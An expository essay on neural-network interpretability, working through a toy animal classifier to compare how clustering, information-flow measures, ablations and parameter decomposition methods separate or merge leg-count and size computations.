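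Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes, and the other gave both inputs fixed, equal weight. They used three kinds of evidence to tell the methods apart:

| Evidence | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a and nudging b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
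| Accuracy when the network keeps only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Averaging treats a and b alike, so under the pizza method, nudging either point should have the same effect, and the scores should depend on a − b. The network with fixed attention fits both predictions. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one of its circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. They concluded that this network used the pizza method and the other used the clock method. They also found that gradually changing the strength of attention moved networks from one method to the other, and that a single network might combine both.

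Later work disputes how much the clock and the pizza differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units similarly narrows down the possible answers, though less sharply, and together the groups single out the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

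The two methods are the same at that level of description but can differ one level down. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that even this lower-level difference doesn't arise in practice. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the units just after the attention step and before the ReLU. In both networks, the inputs to a group of related units formed a nearly flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Averaging two points on a circle produces a disc like this, whereas adding their angles would keep every result on the circle. The supposed clock network also had activations that depended on a − b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method.

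That is strong evidence against the original account of the clock network, but the measured difference in gradients still needs an explanation. Perhaps the two networks' activations have the same form for all 3,481 pairs but respond differently to small changes. No actual pair of numbers produces such changes, so the networks could match on every pair and still differ under intervention.

The dispute matters beyond arithmetic because many researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. If they do, working out how one classifier counts legs would tell us a lot about how others do it.

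### What drives a unit and what it affects

Comparing parts of a network by their algorithms ignores where each part sits in the network. Two units can respond to the same things but have different effects, or the reverse. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call similarity in what drives units "upstream" and similarity in what they affect "downstream". They tested whether grouping units by each kind of similarity gives the same groups.

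They used 249 small networks that read handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Within each layer, they grouped the units by four basic measures:

- Upstream, they measured whether two units' activations varied together across pictures and whether the same changes in the pixels affected both.
- Downstream, they measured whether changing either unit had similar effects on the class scores, and whether the effect of one unit on the network's error depended on the other.

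Lange and colleagues found that the two upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did the two downstream measures, but upstream groups had little in common with downstream groups. They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent groups. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. The networks were small, and their simple task may not divide naturally into parts, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a unit's role from the pictures that activate it.

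The four-animal classifier shows how the two kinds of similarity can come apart. Over equal numbers of the four animals, L and S are uncorrelated, so their upstream similarity is 0 by that measure. To find their downstream similarity, we compare what each adds to the class scores when it rises by 1:

| Quantity | Sparrow | Ostrich | Cat | Horse | No animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
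| S | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

One of the measures Lange and colleagues used multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the two rows' lengths. Here it gives 18/√(40 × 10) = 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Leg count and size would therefore be separate in an upstream grouping and probably together in a downstream one. The downstream similarity is high because both quantities raise every animal's score. Subtracting each row's average over the four animals leaves only the differences between animals, and the similarity is then 0.

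Units with the same upstream behaviour are common too. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, produces groups of units that behave almost identically. A classifier trained this way could plausibly contain several leg counters, and a researcher who found one would have to check whether the others do the same thing.

### Two elephant circuits

A related problem arises when a network is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. In Bushnaq's animal example, the direction for "elephant" is a mixture of attributes, so a circuit that predicts which animals are afraid of mice might check for "grey and big and mammal" and so on. One commenter imagined fine-tuning the model so that it also learned which animals' names score highly in Scrabble. Some new circuits would then check for the old list of attributes plus "high-scoring in Scrabble".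 The mouse circuit would keep the old list because the new data contained nothing about animals' fears. If a researcher had labelled the old list "elephant", it would be unclear what to call the new one.

Bushnaq agreed that a tool should show two circuits that depend on related but distinct directions, rather than report these as the same feature. But he argued that the problem isn't specific to models that build animals out of attributes. Fine-tuning might also slightly shift a model's single arbitrary direction for "elephant", for example to reduce interference from newly learned features, while an old circuit still depended on the old direction.

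If the old list has fifty equally weighted attributes and the new one adds a fifty-first, the two directions are about 8 degrees apart. The old circuit would give the same reading for an elephant and for a large grey mammal that matches it in everything except its Scrabble score. The new circuit's reading would be about 2% lower for that mammal than for the elephant. This difference is small enough to ignore when detecting mentions of elephants, but the circuits aren't interchangeable when tracing how the model predicts fear of mice, because only one of them feeds that prediction.

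Bushnaq thinks it doesn't matter whether the difference between the directions has a meaning, such as a Scrabble score, or is a small arbitrary shift, as long as the tool is precise enough to detect it. That is right if the only question is whether the circuits differ. But a difference with a meaning is much easier to test, because the researcher then knows to look for a large grey mammal with a low-scoring name.

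## How a shared condition on the input ties leg count to size

Leg count and size are uncorrelated over equal numbers of the four animals. But most collections of photographs also include scenes without animals, where L and S are both 0. The two quantities are positively correlated over such a collection, even if the network computes them in separate places.

### What empty scenes do to the statistics

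Suppose one picture in five shows an animal and the four animals are equally common. A typical batch of 100 pictures then has 80 empty scenes and five pictures of each animal. Among the 20 animals, L and S are independent, because a four-legged animal is exactly as likely to be large as a two-legged one. Over all 100 pictures, L averages 0.6, S averages 0.3 and their product averages 0.9, so

covariance = 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.72

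correlation = 0.72 / √(1.64 × 0.41) = 0.88

where 1.64 and 0.41 are the variances of L and S. A researcher who saw a correlation of 0.88 between two units might well conclude that they compute nearly the same thing.

Mutual information measures how many bits knowing one quantity tells us about the other:

I(L; S) = Σ P(l, s) log₂ [P(l, s) / (P(l) P(s))]

L and S are both 0 in 80% of the pictures. If they were independent, this would happen in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the empty scenes contribute 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.64) = 0.26 bits. Each animal appears in 5% of the pictures instead of the 1% that independence would give, so the four together contribute 4 × 0.05 log₂ 5 = 0.46 bits, which brings the total to 0.72 bits.

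The answer to "is there an animal?" carries −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits, exactly the same amount. We can tell from either leg count or size whether there is an animal, and once we know there is one, leg count gives no further information about size.

The result is different if the only animals are sparrows and horses, still in one picture out of five:

| Animals in the collection | Correlation | Mutual information, all pictures | Mutual information, animal pictures only |
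| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.88 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Sparrows and horses | 1 | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |

The presence of an animal still accounts for 0.72 bits. The other 0.2 bits come from the animal pictures, where leg count now determines size. This contributes one bit per animal picture, and a fifth of the pictures contain animals.

These figures depend as much on the collection as on the quantities. With all four animals, if 1% of pictures showed an animal, the correlation would be 0.90 but the mutual information would be 0.08 bits. If 99% did, both figures would be 0.08. The correlation also depends on recording a missing animal as zero legs and zero size. If we recorded a missing animal as the averages for animals, L = 3 and S = 1.5, the correlation would be zero, but the mutual information would still be 0.72 bits.

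The statistician Karl Pearson found the same effect in skull measurements. According to *Simpson paradox*, the correlation between length and breadth was 0.087 for males and −0.042 for females, but 0.197 when he pooled them. *Pearson's Shock* quotes his conclusion that a mixture of different groups will show some correlation even if none of the groups does by itself.

In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's terminology, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, the presence of an animal "screens off" leg count from size. This doesn't show that both computations depend on an animal detector inside the network, because a factor can meet the statistical conditions for a common cause without being one, as the same encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains. A correct "animal" label in each picture's filename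 would screen off L from S perfectly, though the network never reads it, and so would an animal detector that feeds neither computation.

### Three wirings with the same statistics

Suppose the classifier has two tracks, one for each quantity. The leg track takes a raw measurement u of leg-like shapes, and the size track takes a raw measurement v of the main object. In an empty scene these might respond to a table's legs and the size of a sofa. An animal detector A, which is 1 when there is an animal and 0 otherwise, keeps such measurements from getting through:

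L = ReLU(u − 4(1 − A))

S = ReLU(v − 2(1 − A))

If A is 1, the measurements pass unchanged. If A is 0, both outputs are 0, provided u is at most 4 and v at most 2. The network could arrange this in several ways:

- Separate: each track has its own animal detector.
- Shared: one detector feeds both tracks.
- Chained: the leg track has a detector, and the size track lets its measurement through only if L is above 0.

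All three wirings give the same L and S for every picture in the collection, so all have a correlation of 0.88 and mutual information of 0.72 bits. To tell them apart, the researcher can zero one part at a time while the network processes a cat, which normally gives L = 4 and S = 1:

| Zeroed part | Separate | Shared | Chained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leg track's detector | L = 0, S = 1 | L = 0, S = 0 | L = 0, S = 0 |
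| The size track's detector | L = 4, S = 0 | L = 0, S = 0 | No such detector |
| L itself | L = 0, S = 1 | L = 0, S = 1 | L = 0, S = 0 |
| S itself | L = 4, S = 0 | L = 4, S = 0 | L = 4, S = 0 |

Zeroing the leg track's detector distinguishes the separate wiring from the other two, and zeroing L distinguishes the chained wiring, so the researcher needs both tests to tell all three apart. The researcher also has to look at S rather than the final answer, because when L is 0 the classifier outputs "no animal" whether S is 0 or 1.

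The replacement value matters too. Many researchers replace a unit's activation with its average instead of zero. The average of L is 0.6, which is still above 0, so in the chained wiring S would stay at 1 and they would miss the dependence. An interchange intervention with an ostrich has the same weakness, because it changes the cat's L from 4 to 2 and leaves S at 1 in all three wirings. The swaps between animals that supported the causal model earlier therefore can't show whether size depends on finding legs, since that test needs an empty scene as the source.

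More photographs wouldn't help either, because in this collection L is above 0 exactly when there is an animal. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) proves a similar limit for models in which one variable controls how strongly another acts. If two candidates for the controlling variable are always proportional, different models can fit the data equally well, and more of the same data doesn't show which is right. A method that groups weights because the network uses them on the same inputs has a related problem.

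Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Zeroing L and then S produces this pattern in both the separate and the shared wiring, so a double dissociation doesn't show that two computations share nothing upstream. In the chained wiring, the dissociation goes only one way.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations between directions as well as units. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks built from tanh units, removing groups of units missed the separation between these two tasks,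 giving a dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation first, and to 0.47 with a more general linear map.

Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for the content and style of images, but they tested these by retrieving similar images rather than by zeroing either subspace. Every image in that test had both a content and a style, with no equivalent of an empty scene, so the test doesn't show how well such a method works for two quantities that are absent from the same images.

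### Ducks, shadows and information under intervention

Suppose a network outputs the number of ducks and the number of shadows in a picture. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts share a lot of information, and so do the parts of the network that compute them, even if those parts never exchange signals.

Subtracting the information that both tracks get from the picture doesn't fix this. The picture determines every activation in the network, so once we hold it fixed, the tracks share no further information. That is true even when one part uses another's result. Suppose the input is 345,789. One unit divides it by three to get 115,263, and another adds that result to the input to get 461,052. The second unit relies on the first, but the input alone determines both outputs.

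One proposed solution is to measure mutual information under intervention. The researcher sets part B to values drawn from its usual distribution, regardless of the picture, and records how part C responds:

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P*(c)]

Here do(b) means setting B to b instead of waiting for it to occur, and P*(c) is how often C equals c over all these interventions. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) had already defined this quantity and called it information flow. In one of its examples, a simple case of the shared wiring, two parts copy the same random bit. The copies share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow between them is 0.

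To apply the measure to the classifier, we have to decide what the raw measurements are in empty scenes. Suppose the furniture gives u = 2 or 4 and v = 1 or 2, equally often and independently. The flows in bits are then:

| From and to | Separate | Shared | Chained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L to S | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Leg track's detector to S | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| S to L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the chained wiring, we set L to 0 in 80% of the runs, and S is 0 in those runs. In the other 20%, S is 1 or 2 equally often. S has 0.92 bits of uncertainty overall, and an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits remains once we know L, so the flow from L to S is 0.72 bits. The two flows into S distinguish all three wirings, which ordinary mutual information does not.

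The result depends on how the size track treats furniture. If v were 0 in every empty scene, forcing L above 0 there would have no effect on S, and the flow from L to S would fall to 0.10 bits. It would be 0.26 bits if we used the ordinary frequencies of S in the denominator instead of P*. The researchers who proposed the measure for neural networks didn't specify which denominator to use.

They had also tried it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses, had not proved that it was the right measure, and were unsure which values to give B. They hoped to use it to score how modular a whole network is, by finding the division into two parts with the least information passing between them. The shared wiring complicates this, because if each track has to go in a different part, the detector must go with one of them, and information then passes to the other part.

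*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives a case where information flow misses a real influence. The equivalent here is a unit that outputs 1 if exactly one of "four-legged" and "large" is true, so it responds to cats and ostriches. If we set "four-legged" at random across the four animals, the unit is active half the time with either value, so the information flow from "four-legged" to the unit is 0. Yet for any given animal, changing "four-legged" flips the unit's output.

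Janzing and colleagues instead cut a single connection and feed its receiving end with values from randomly chosen pictures, leaving everything else unchanged. The strength of the connection is the relative entropy between the original and altered distributions, which measures how far apart they are. This is 1 bit for "four-legged" in the cat-and-ostrich unit and 0.72 bits for the link from L to S in the chained wiring. Holding the other input fixed before measuring the flow would also give 1 bit for the cat-and-ostrich unit, but they show that this method can fail when one input copies the other, because fixing one then fixes both.

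Flows don't add up the way mutual information does, as *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) also notes. In the shared wiring, the detector sends 0.72 bits to L, and 0.72 bits to S while we hold L fixed. But it sends only 0.72 bits to the pair, because both receive the same yes or no. A researcher therefore can't expect the flows through a network's connections to sum to the total.

### Which combinations occur

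The statistics of the pictures can also affect whether a network represents two quantities in separate units. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) prove that this depends mostly on the quantities' joint range, meaning which combinations of their values occur. Independence is sufficient for separate units but not necessary.

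Their proof concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes quantities and then reconstructs them:

z = W_in x + b_in, x = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

In our case x is the pair (L, S) and z holds the activations, which can't be negative. Among all such networks, they consider the one that minimises the mean of ‖z‖² plus λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²), so both large activations and large weights are costly. With l and s as L and S minus their averages, every unit in the best network depends on only one quantity if and only if

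(min[w₁l + w₂s])² + 2w₁w₂ · mean(ls) > (w₁ min l)² + (w₂ min s)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. (If a quantity reaches further below its average than above it, we first flip its sign.)

The inequality compares the cost of one mixed unit with the cost of two pure units that could replace it. Each unit gets the smallest constant that keeps its output from going negative. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the mixed unit is L − S, the unit P from the rotated version of the classifier. Its mean squared activation depends on the collection:

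| Pictures | Mixed unit | Two pure units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four animals, no empty scenes | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Sparrows and horses, no empty scenes | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Four animals and 80% empty scenes | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Sparrows and horses and 80% empty scenes | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The condition fails if the mixed unit is more efficient for even one pair of weights, so the best network has mixed units for the last three collections. To show that it has only pure units for the four animals alone, we would have to check every pair of weights. We can avoid this by using a result from Dorrell and colleagues that the quantities separate if all the extreme combinations occur. Sparrow, ostrich, cat and horse are the four corners of the range of L and S, and removing cats and ostriches removes two corners.

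Adding empty scenes extends the range down to 0, and the corners become (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2). No picture shows a large animal with no legs or a size-zero animal with four legs, so (0, 2) and (4, 0) are missing even when the collection includes all four animals.

A missing corner doesn't always lead to mixing. The full condition still fails when 90% of the pictures show animals, but it would hold again at 99%. Like the correlation, the outcome also depends on how we record an absent animal. If we recorded an empty scene as L = 3 and S = 1.5, it would fall in the middle of the four animals and all the corners would be present.

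Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with non-linear networks. They trained one network on images with a single lit pixel to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the units much more mixed than adding a similar amount of dependence while keeping the corners. They also trained a linear recurrent network to output its position and its displacement from a reward as it moved through simulated rooms. Its units stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations increased, and mixed only when every room had a fixed reward location.

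In both networks, activations couldn't be negative, and training penalised large weights and large activations. Without such constraints, the lit-pixel network didn't separate the two quantities even when they were independent. Training an ordinary classifier often penalises large weights but seldom large activations, and the classifier only has to choose a class, not reconstruct L and S. So the theory gives a reason to expect mixing when two quantities switch off together, but it doesn't firmly predict mixing in any particular classifier.

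A unit may also appear mixed because the analysis leaves out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed just one of them. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third were mixed. Similarly, a researcher who measures only leg count and size could mistake a pure animal detector for a mixed unit, because the detector has a correlation of 0.94 with each.

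The angle between the directions for L and S is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compress lists of the words in internet texts. When features tend to occur together, the networks can arrange them so that each strengthens the other's signal, while ReLUs still suppress false positives. Overlapping directions for leg count and size could therefore reflect how often the two occur together, whether or not they share any computation.

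### Independent evidence within a class

Grouping pictures by exact class would hide the one-bit link between leg count and size that appears when we group them by whether they show an animal. Every cat in the example has L = 4 and S = 1, so within the class "cat" neither quantity gives any information about the other. The same is true of every class, however the classifier is wired, even if the only animals are sparrows and horses.

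In a real network, L and S would vary a little from one cat to another, and any correlation left within the class would be more informative. But that correlation could come from another shared condition. For example, a cat half hidden behind a sofa shows fewer legs and looks smaller.

Independence within classes also determines how a network should combine evidence. Suppose the classes are "animal" and "no animal", and two imperfect circuits detect legs and an animal-sized body, respectively. Out of 1,000 pictures, 200 show an animal, so the prior odds of an animal are 1:4. The leg circuit fires for 120 of the animal pictures and 40 of the others, so the odds are 3:1 when it fires. The size circuit fires for 160 of the animal pictures and 40 of the others, so the odds are 4:1 when it fires.

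If the circuits are independent within each class, both fire for 200 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 96 animals and for 800 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2 other pictures. The odds are then 48:1. We can get this directly from the separate odds O₁ and O₂ and the prior odds O₀:

log O = log O₁ + log O₂ − log O₀

Each circuit's odds already include the prior, so adding their logs counts the prior twice, and we have to subtract the prior log-odds once. Here that gives odds of 3 × 4 ÷ ¼ = 48, or 48:1. Without the subtraction we would get 12:1, which is right only when the prior odds are even. With n circuits, we subtract the prior log-odds n − 1 times.

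The two circuits fire together for 98 of the 1,000 pictures, about three times the 32 expected if they were independent. Two circuits that each provide good evidence for the same class will normally be correlated, so the correlation does not indicate that they do the same job.

Addition suits neural networks because a unit starts by adding up its inputs, and the difference between two class scores usually represents the log-odds of one class against the other. In the four-animal classifier, the cat score minus the sparrow score is 2L − 6, which depends only on leg count, and the cat score minus the horse score is 1.5 − S, which depends only on size.

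When evidence is parallel, ablating one circuit can leave the network's answer unchanged. Removing the size circuit's contribution from the sum lowers the odds from 48:1 to 3:1, but the network still answers "animal". A researcher who measured only accuracy on such pictures might conclude that the circuit did nothing. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this mistake.

The rule fails if the circuits make the same mistakes. Suppose a faulty detector feeds both circuits and makes them fire for the same 40 pictures without an animal, while their responses to animals stay independent. Both then fire for 96 animals and 40 other pictures, so the true odds of an animal are 2.4:1, lower than for either circuit alone. A last layer that treated them as independent evidence would still calculate 48:1, though further training on such pictures would tend to correct its weights.

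## How methods that divide up the weights separate or merge the two

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of parameter components, each meant to carry out one mechanism. A component matters for a picture if removing it changes the network's output on that picture. For leg count and size, the question is then whether the network needs both computations on the same pictures, rather than whether the two vary together.

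### Components that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that add up to the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input. Their example is a language model's knowledge that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many units and several layers, but removing them should not change how the model handles a text about something else.

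The last layer of the four-animal classifier has ten weights, two for each class. One component could hold the five weights on L, which are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 0, and another could hold the five on S, which are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 0. The two components add up to the whole layer. Each has rank one, so it computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and adds one fixed pattern, scaled by that sum, to the outputs.

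In a real network the components are unknown, so Braun and colleagues start with random ones and adjust them by gradient descent. Their method is called attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input x, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component P_c affects the output, and marks the k components with the largest effects as active (s_c = 1, and 0 for the rest). Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

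faithfulness = Σ (θ − Σ_c P_c)²

minimality = D[f(x; θ), f(x; Σ_c s_c P_c)]

simplicity = Σ_c s_c Σ |λ|^p

Here θ is the original weights, f(x; θ) is the network's output, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The λ's are the singular values of a component's matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so with p at or below 1, the simplicity loss favours low-rank components that occupy few layers.

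The choice of k can decide whether leg count and size merge. For a cat, removing the component for L changes the class scores by 8, 8, 16, 16 and 0, a root mean square of 11.3. Removing the component for S changes them by only 1, 2, 1, 2 and 0, a root mean square of 1.4. If the method can keep only one component for each animal picture, it drops size and gets the scores wrong, so training can reduce the error by combining the two into one component of rank two. If it can keep two, leg count and size can stay separate. Nobody would know the right k for a real network in advance.

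### Removing pieces at random

Braun and colleagues require that the inactive components can be removed partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output. They add this requirement because the active components can give the right output even when the decomposition reveals nothing about how the original network works. For example, one could take a large set of expert networks unrelated to the original and add to each an equal share of the difference between the original weights and the experts' sum. The experts would then add up to the original network, and a single expert could handle each input.

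Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build that requirement into training. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and train a small network for each piece to predict its causal importance g, from 0 to 1, for the current input. They then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while a piece with g = 0 may end up anywhere between fully present and absent. The training loss has four terms:

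- the faithfulness loss, as before
- the difference between the original output and the output with every layer randomly weakened
- the same difference with only one layer weakened at a time
- the sum of g^p over all the pieces, which pushes the predicted importances towards 0

The ablation is random because there are infinitely many combinations to check. Each training step tries one, so any harmful combination could turn up.

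Suppose a layer passes (L, S) on unchanged, and someone describes it with one piece for each of the four animals. The cat piece measures how far an activation extends along the cat's direction and outputs (4, 1) scaled to match, and the others work the same way. A fifth piece, labelled unimportant for every picture, makes up the difference from the true weights. With only the cat piece active, a cat gives (4, 1), which is correct. But if a random draw also leaves the horse piece on, it adds (3.6, 1.8), and the output becomes (7.6, 2.8). The reconstruction loss penalises this error, so it discourages describing the layer as a list of animals when the layer doesn't treat animals separately, which a sparse autoencoder's training does not do.

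### An identity matrix in two pieces

Both methods have found known mechanisms in small artificial networks. One test used the network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Braun and colleagues recovered five components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too small. The random version's components had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and were within 1% of the right size.

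Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two layers. An autoencoder-like method could keep splitting features in such a layer. Their method could use up to 20 rank-one pieces, but it found only two non-negligible ones in the identity matrix, along with one for each of the five features. The identity matrix has rank two, so it needs at least two such pieces. Almost every input needs both pieces, so they grouped them into one component that carries out the whole map.

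If the two dimensions held leg count and size, grouping the pieces would put both quantities in one component. The pieces needn't correspond to leg count and size either. One valid split has a piece that reads L and a piece that reads S, and another has pieces that read L + S and L − S, like units Q and P. Both splits add up to the identity matrix and use two pieces for every animal, so nothing in the method favors the split into leg count and size.

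The two methods can also disagree about merging, as a test on a network that computed 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden units shows. Both methods split the hidden units' incoming weights by function. For the outgoing weights, Braun and colleagues also reported about one component per function, but Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 pieces that were used together and treated them as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. Their version matches the original network more closely, which supports their reading, but they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right. They also found that too heavy a penalty on importance breaks the large component into roughly one piece per function. The number of mechanisms a method finds can therefore depend on its settings, even in a network this small.

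### Searching for the worst combination

Random ablation can miss combinations that do serious damage. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same unit. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the unit by 3. If each is weakened by a random amount, the average error is 1. With 100 such pairs feeding the unit, the errors mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 12. The worst combination would produce an error of 300.

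In their 2026 work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used adversarial ablation as well as random ablation. For each input, they used gradient ascent to look for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most, and trained the decomposition to withstand that removal.

They also added a penalty on how often each piece is used, because a rank-one piece can still do more than one job. For example, a piece that reads "feathers plus fur" and writes to a single unit has rank one, but it could combine a mechanism for birds with one for mammals. The penalty favors splitting such a piece.

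Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces when they decomposed the language model's 24 weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each position in a text. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same.

The decomposition didn't match the original model perfectly. Randomly weakening the unimportant pieces raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The decomposition could withstand about 20 steps of adversarial search, but after 160 steps its output was nothing like the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*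 concludes that we can be confident that pieces meeting the method's conditions are real computational structure. That seems too strong while a longer search can still break the decomposition.

The adversarial test exposed explanations that looked convincing without it. The model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that were enough to raise this to 0.895. One group of pieces carried the information that the princess is female, and the other detected the verb and made a pronoun more likely. Randomly ablating everything else gave an even higher probability, 0.969. But adversarial ablation brought it below 0.0005, so the discarded pieces were evidently relevant. A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 pieces, and the probability under that ablation was then 0.443.

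Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most work that identifies subnetworks by masking without an adversary. Lepori and colleagues used learned masks of this general kind to find subnetworks for "inside", "contact" and "number" in image networks.

None of these three papers decomposes an image classifier, though Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) list vision models among the domains they would like to try next. We therefore have to work through the example to predict what the method would do with leg count and size.

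### Four animals and a spider

Suppose we add a spider class to the classifier, with L = 8 and a class score of 8L − 32. The score doesn't use size, and it never wins for any of the other animals. The spiders in our pictures are small, so S = 1. To see which components a picture needs, we convert the class scores into probabilities in the usual way (by exponentiating them and dividing by the total) and remove one component of the last layer at a time. The table gives the probability of the correct class:

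| Picture | Both components | Without size | Without leg count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 52% | 62% | 16% |
| Ostrich | 54% | 14% | 38% |
| Cat | 55% | 72% | 0% |
| Horse | 55% | 16% | 0% |
| Spider | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Removing either component substantially changes the probabilities for the original four animals, but changes nothing in an empty scene. The classifier would still label the sparrow and the cat correctly without the size component, so comparing only its answers would hide that component's effect on them.

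If the pictures contain no spiders, the classifier needs leg count and size on exactly the same inputs, so a method that groups pieces by joint use will merge them. With spiders included, the method can separate them, because the classifier needs leg count but not size to recognize a spider.

The 2025 random version would have trouble using that reason, because it predicts a piece's importance only from what that piece reads. The size piece reads 1 for both a spider and a cat, so the prediction has to be the same for both. The method could instead split the layer into a piece that reads L and a piece that reads L − 8S. With suitable output weights, the two pieces still add up to the original layer, and the second is unnecessary for a spider because it reads 8 − 8 = 0. This would separate the weights, but not into leg count and size. The 2026 version predicts importance from activations throughout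 the network, so it could detect that the picture shows a spider and mark the ordinary size piece as unimportant.

Skipping the grouping step would avoid the merger, but it would also leave the leg counter split up. Each piece in these later versions lies in a single weight matrix, so a leg counter that runs through five layers would appear as at least five pieces. The grouping step puts these pieces together because they are used together, and it joins the leg counter to the size track for the same reason.

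### When merging is cheaper

Exact agreement is too strict a condition for grouping, since two pieces might be used together on all but one picture in a million. Braun and colleagues instead ask which grouping gives the shorter description of what the network uses on each input. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂ C bits, and recording how strongly a rank-one piece acts takes α bits. For a picture that needs both leg count and size, the costs are:

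separate: 2 log₂ C + 2α

merged: log₂ C + 2α

Merging saves log₂ C bits because one name covers both pieces. But a picture that needs only leg count costs log₂ C + α bits if the two are separate and log₂ C + 2α if they are merged, since the merged description has to include size as well. Merging is therefore cheaper overall when

(pictures that need both) × log₂ C > (pictures that need only one) × α

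Take C = 1,024, so that a name costs 10 bits, and let α be 20 bits. With 20 pictures of the original animals, the total depends on how many spiders we add:

| Spider pictures | Separate | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,200 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 5 | 1,350 bits | 1,250 bits |
| 10 | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 15 | 1,650 bits | 1,750 bits |

Rare exceptions don't force a split between the two computations. Merging them would still score better even with five spiders, which would make the spider as common as each of the other animals.

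The result also depends on α. If α were 50 bits, the break-even point would be four spiders, and five would be enough to separate the components. Braun and colleagues use α to set how finely the network is decomposed. At α = 0, everything merges into the original network, while a very large α leaves only rank-one components. The 2026 paper includes a grouping algorithm based on the same principle, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most of the individual pieces were already interpretable.

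### Is the merger a mistake?

Merging the two components accurately describes when the network uses its weights, as long as no picture in the data needs one component without the other. The merged component still has rank two, so it carries two numbers, and a researcher can look inside it and swap one number at a time.

The swaps between a cat and an ostrich changed leg count and size separately, so the network computes more than one quantity. Grouping components by joint use misses this separation because it records only whether a picture needs a component, not which value the component carries. Over equal numbers of the four animals, leg count does not predict size, but every picture needs both.

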